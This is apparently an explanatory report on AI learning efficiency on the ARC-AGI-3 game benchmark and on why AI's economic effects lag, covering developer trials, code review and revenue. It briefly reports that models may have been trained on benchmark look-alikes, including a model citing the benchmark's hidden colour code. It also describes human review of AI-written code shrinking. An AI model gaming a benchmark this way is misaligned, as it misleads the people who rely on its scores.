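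The designers left letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", out of the games. Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes knowing that objects persist, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. Evolution may well have given people this knowledge, so people doing better than models on these games could not confirm Sutskever's argument from mathematics.

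ARC Prize counts actions because they show how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy. For each level,

score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the player took)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25% and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize also stops an agent after five times the baseline, so an agent that finished every level just before that limit would score only 4%. Thinking is free, since reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

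People can solve every game in the sense that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tested it finished it. The designers dropped candidate games that didn't meet this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 first attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. Everyone who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 people solved bp35.

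The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A commenter on the forum GreaterWrong, momom2, objects that this guarantees a high human score because it leaves out the people who failed. This is a fair objection to the label "100%". OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Other tests use different groups of people for comparison. According to *VISTA* (2026), which compares an AI system with people on several of these tests, the human scores for the benchmark GameWorld come from two computer science graduate students. For AI GameStore, 106 people were recruited online, and their median score counts as 100. "Human level" can therefore mean different things on the two sets of games.

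### How models caught up

At the release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher, and the harness made a large difference. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games in the table to test companies' models but has not published them.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Semi-private | 0.50% | – |
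| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames, too few to cover one level of the game vc33 that takes about 50 actions.

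OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the oldest history with a summary, which tripled the score and cut the model's output to a sixth. The model had seemed slow to learn partly because it had lost its record of earlier steps. Chen, Singh and colleagues similarly found that agents repeat steps when the harness has removed the record of them.

GPT-6 Astra's results separate the effects of memory and deliberation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on one with OpenAI's own context management. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 96.7% is 34 points higher than Astra's score on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the two models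 used different harnesses.

ARC Prize reports both results because it considers them answers to different questions. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should cope with it. The other harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person doesn't forget their plan after every key press.

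On that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so Astra's lead over a typical tester is probably larger. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

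An agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) shows the same pattern. It cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and needed a median of 0.77 times the baseline number of actions. That median excludes the 40 levels it didn't clear.

### What the rise shows about learning

These results contradict the simplest version of Sutskever's claim, that a model always needs far more experience than a person to learn something new. By September 2026, one model could work out an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than people needed, within a single session and without any change to its parameters.

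The results don't show how Astra came to learn this way. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them, leaving it little need to adapt. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the benchmark's number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark. To make this kind of preparation harder, the designers made the private games differ from the public ones. ARC Prize doesn't report what Astra trained on, so it may have practised on similar games.

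The number of actions is also only one measure of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra learned from less experience but used far more money and computing.

The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and players know their strategy worked when they complete a level. The games can therefore help answer Patel's question about the amount of practice but not his question about teaching without a gradable reward. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

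### What counts as prior experience

Astra looks like the faster learner if we count only actions in the new game, but people look better if we count everything that came before. Patel suggested that the human equivalent of pre-training could be the first 15 or so years of life, or the three billion years of evolution. Sutskever replied that pre-training is meant to fill both roles but uses an enormous amount of data. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less, but "whatever they do know, they know much more deeply somehow".

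Neither count is obviously right. Someone choosing between a person and a model for a new job cares how much more practice each will need, but working out whether companies could train models with far less data requires counting pre-training too. Evolution is even harder to count, because nobody can say how many examples it is worth. Sutskever also raised the possibility that human neurons do more computing than researchers think, which would make the comparison less favourable to people.

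*PotARCin* (2026) offers one way to measure how deeply a model knows something. It uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first benchmark, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* also tests whether the model can define the rule, classify examples, generate new ones, edit them and reverse the rule. GPT-5.4 produced the right grid for 84.2% of puzzles but passed all five further tests for only 46.6%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 87.6% and 37.6%.

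Some of this drop is expected because passing all five tests is harder than passing any one of them. If GPT-5.4's results on the five tests were independent, its pass rates would lead it to pass all five 34% of the time. It did so 46.6% of the time, which shows that it often either grasped a rule or didn't. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting. Sutskever's claim would be supported if people who find the right grid failed the other five tests much less often than the models did.

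### Learning on the job

Sutskever thought the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) had misled people into expecting a finished system that can do every job. By that standard, he said, a person is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined a system like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that companies would send out to learn to work as a programmer or a doctor.

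Such a system has to keep what it learns after the session ends. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) measured this with 25 kinds of ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that recurred with new grids over a stream of 200 puzzles. They penalized the learner for every wrong answer and every worked example it requested. They then froze the learner and tested it on new versions of the familiar puzzles and on 100 kinds it had never seen. They compared its penalties with those of a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle.

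| What the model Qwen3.5-9B kept | Saving on familiar puzzles | Saving on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The worked examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each kind of puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| New parameters, trained on a stronger model's replies | 57% | 29% |

Notes failed partly because models often weren't shown the right ones or told what to store. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but before presenting each puzzle the harness picked only six notes to show it. The right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 occasions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also made no measurable savings in three harnesses until the researchers told it what to store. With detailed instructions to write, check and reuse programs, it achieved savings of 62% to 72% on familiar puzzles but still none measurable on unseen ones.

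The experiment also bears on Patel's example of a mentor. When GLM-5.3 Flash played the whole stream and wrote notes for Qwen3.5-9B, the weaker model saved only 6% on familiar puzzles. It saved 34% when both models also had the detailed instructions, but again saved nothing measurable on new kinds of puzzle. Training Qwen3.5-9B to imitate its mentor's replies worked much better, raising the share of unseen puzzles it solved from 18% to about half.

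Part of that gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model had solved 31 in 100 without one. The method also needs a stronger model as a teacher, with its full reasoning available, and the researchers' attempts to do without a teacher failed. So a model can learn from a teacher without a grader scoring its work, but in this experiment it had to be retrained to do so.

Most of these runs used small models on the easiest version of the benchmark, and no people took part. A person needs about 30 seconds on average for such a puzzle, so a volunteer could finish the stream of 200 in under two hours. Giving the same stream to volunteers and to GPT-6 Astra would show how much each remembers when a puzzle returns and how much earlier puzzles help with new ones.

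## Why the economic effect can lag behind the models

Several people have to act before anyone earns money from a model's work. Suppose a company sells booking software to dentists, and an agent writes a feature that reminds patients of their appointments. Someone first has to give the agent the task and details such as which clinics may send text messages. Then a programmer has to review the code, the company has to release it, and dentists have to start using it. If the agent saves two days of programming but the code waits three weeks for review and no dentist turns the feature on, the company gains almost nothing.

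### Handing over the work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI affected the speed of experienced programmers. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR took tasks from the open-source projects of 16 developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. Companies have since replaced those AI tools, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

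METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the study. Suppose AI speeds up three of a developer's ten tasks tenfold and does nothing for the other seven. If she withholds those three to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup.

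In a later survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use the time they save on tasks that were barely worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

To avoid self-reports, Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's Codex program would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, people produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of the days they contributed. These contributors were working on a coding agent, so they probably use such tools better than most programmers.

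An agent also needs facts and tools in a form it can use. In *RL turns smart models into useful products*, the machine-learning researcher tmychow describes building a system that fills in company figures while an analyst types. In the logs, tmychow found that the database had rejected requests because the model wrote "sg&a" instead of "selling, general and administrative", and made the database accept both. After corrections like this and a few hours of reinforcement learning, a small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 93%, compared with 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. The test used artificial prompts, but the result suggests that some failures disappear when someone adapts the model and the software around it to one job. tmychow blames the models' limited economic effect on their lack of reliability, speed and fit with business processes, and adds that few teams can do both the research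 and the customer work such a project requires.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much extra code turns into finished software. The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted one of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that the developer supervises; and agents that work alone and submit finished pull requests. It compares each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

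The gains shrank at almost every stage. Developers with all three kinds of tool made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases. In the table, 1.0 means no change.

| Stage | All three kinds of tool | Autocomplete alone | Formula's prediction for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 3.28 | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
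| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The last column comes from a model of production in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as testing and review. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If human effort stays the same, their estimates give

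gain at one stage = (0.75 × (gain at the stage before)⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43%, but even an unlimited increase raises it by only 59%. After all five steps, the tripling of code with autocomplete raises releases by 9%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise them by about the same amount. A much better code writer would therefore hardly change the number of releases unless it also helped with the later stages. Agents help there because they can assemble whole pull requests, and their gains in files, commits and pull requests were mostly larger than the formula predicts.

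Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. They chose its two numbers to fit the five autocomplete results, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The gain in releases was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or the supervised agent in GitHub Copilot. All of them adopted their tools by December 2025, before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

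### The queue for review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

| | Before the announcement | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
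| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, but not all of that was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. Two other methods gave gains of less than 20%, and one of those estimates was too uncertain to rule out zero. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

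The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company handled the extra work mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing, and the extra human reviews were mostly approvals without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same person.

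Less human review did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to make a repair than to add a new feature. These measures would miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Agents have a poor record at judging finished work, which is a reason to expect some damage of this kind.

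Review may be holding up better elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the study, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI involvement. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them, so it may come from a few prolific contributors.

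### Software that nobody uses

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in the main app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. But total use of each month's new programs during their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

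Many of the added apps may be bad, partly because of the models that wrote them. But even good apps compete for limited attention, and users may take longer than three months to find them. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. They also had no data on software that companies build for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

### Profits and sales

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, suggests that companies are building more of their own software. In the survey, 32% said that their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The buyer saves money but the seller loses a sale, so the effect on total profits is smaller than the buyer's saving.

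Eighty percent of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. That share doesn't reflect growth at firms that already had a gain, since a firm whose gain rose from 1% to 4% of profit is counted the same way in both years. But the proportion who reported a significant effect of at least 5% also stayed at about 6%. These figures are people's impressions rather than audited accounts, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own work.

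AI companies' revenue is evidence against a large lag, since it shows that customers are willing to pay. OpenAI's chief financial officer reported that the company's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion.

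Later figures are lower. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI told investors that same month that it was earning about $50 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was unchanged at the end of November and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Revenue for July to September was $10 billion. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, more than half of the quarter's total, although the sources may have counted contracts differently.

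AI companies' revenue has nevertheless grown fast. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had almost tripled in a year. Anthropic's was about $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, when it had grown by more than 140%. The two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Together they come to about $108 billion at an annual rate, roughly 0.1% of world output.

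Revenue is an imperfect measure of how useful the models are. Customers may be paying for trials they will later abandon, or gaining far more than they pay. OpenAI also sold its services at a loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports a quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion, so the company spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Its customers might buy less at a price that covered its costs. Anthropic lost only $567 million, so its sales are stronger evidence that customers find the models worth what they cost.

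### What the lag says about the models

Slow adoption and unreliable work can both hold back the economic effect, and the need for review involves both. Demirer and colleagues treat review as a human bottleneck, but how much review a change needs depends on how often the model is wrong. A careful company has to check every change if one in ten contains a serious mistake, but it could check a sample if the rate were one in ten thousand. A shortage of reviewers is therefore partly due to the model's error rate, even though the delay arises in the company.

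If the models are limiting output, output should jump when people who already use a tool get a better model. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in 2025. The developers' extra commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. Autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the study period, showed no such rise. This suggests that the earlier models were limiting the developers' output.

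He and colleagues were less certain. At their company, the gain grew as developers used AI more, and the researchers could not separate this from the effect of new models. They tested their method by pretending that a model had come out in August 2025, and the fake release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. This result may count against their method less than they thought, because Demirer and colleagues list both Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as released that month.

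He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is compatible with no gain. Both kinds of project belonged to the same company, with the same AI budget and target, so slow adoption by the company as a whole cannot explain the difference. Weak generalization by the models could explain it if the older code was less like their training data. Much of that code was written in Ruby, while the newer projects used TypeScript, Python and Go. But old code is often harder for people to change too, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of its age from that of its technology.
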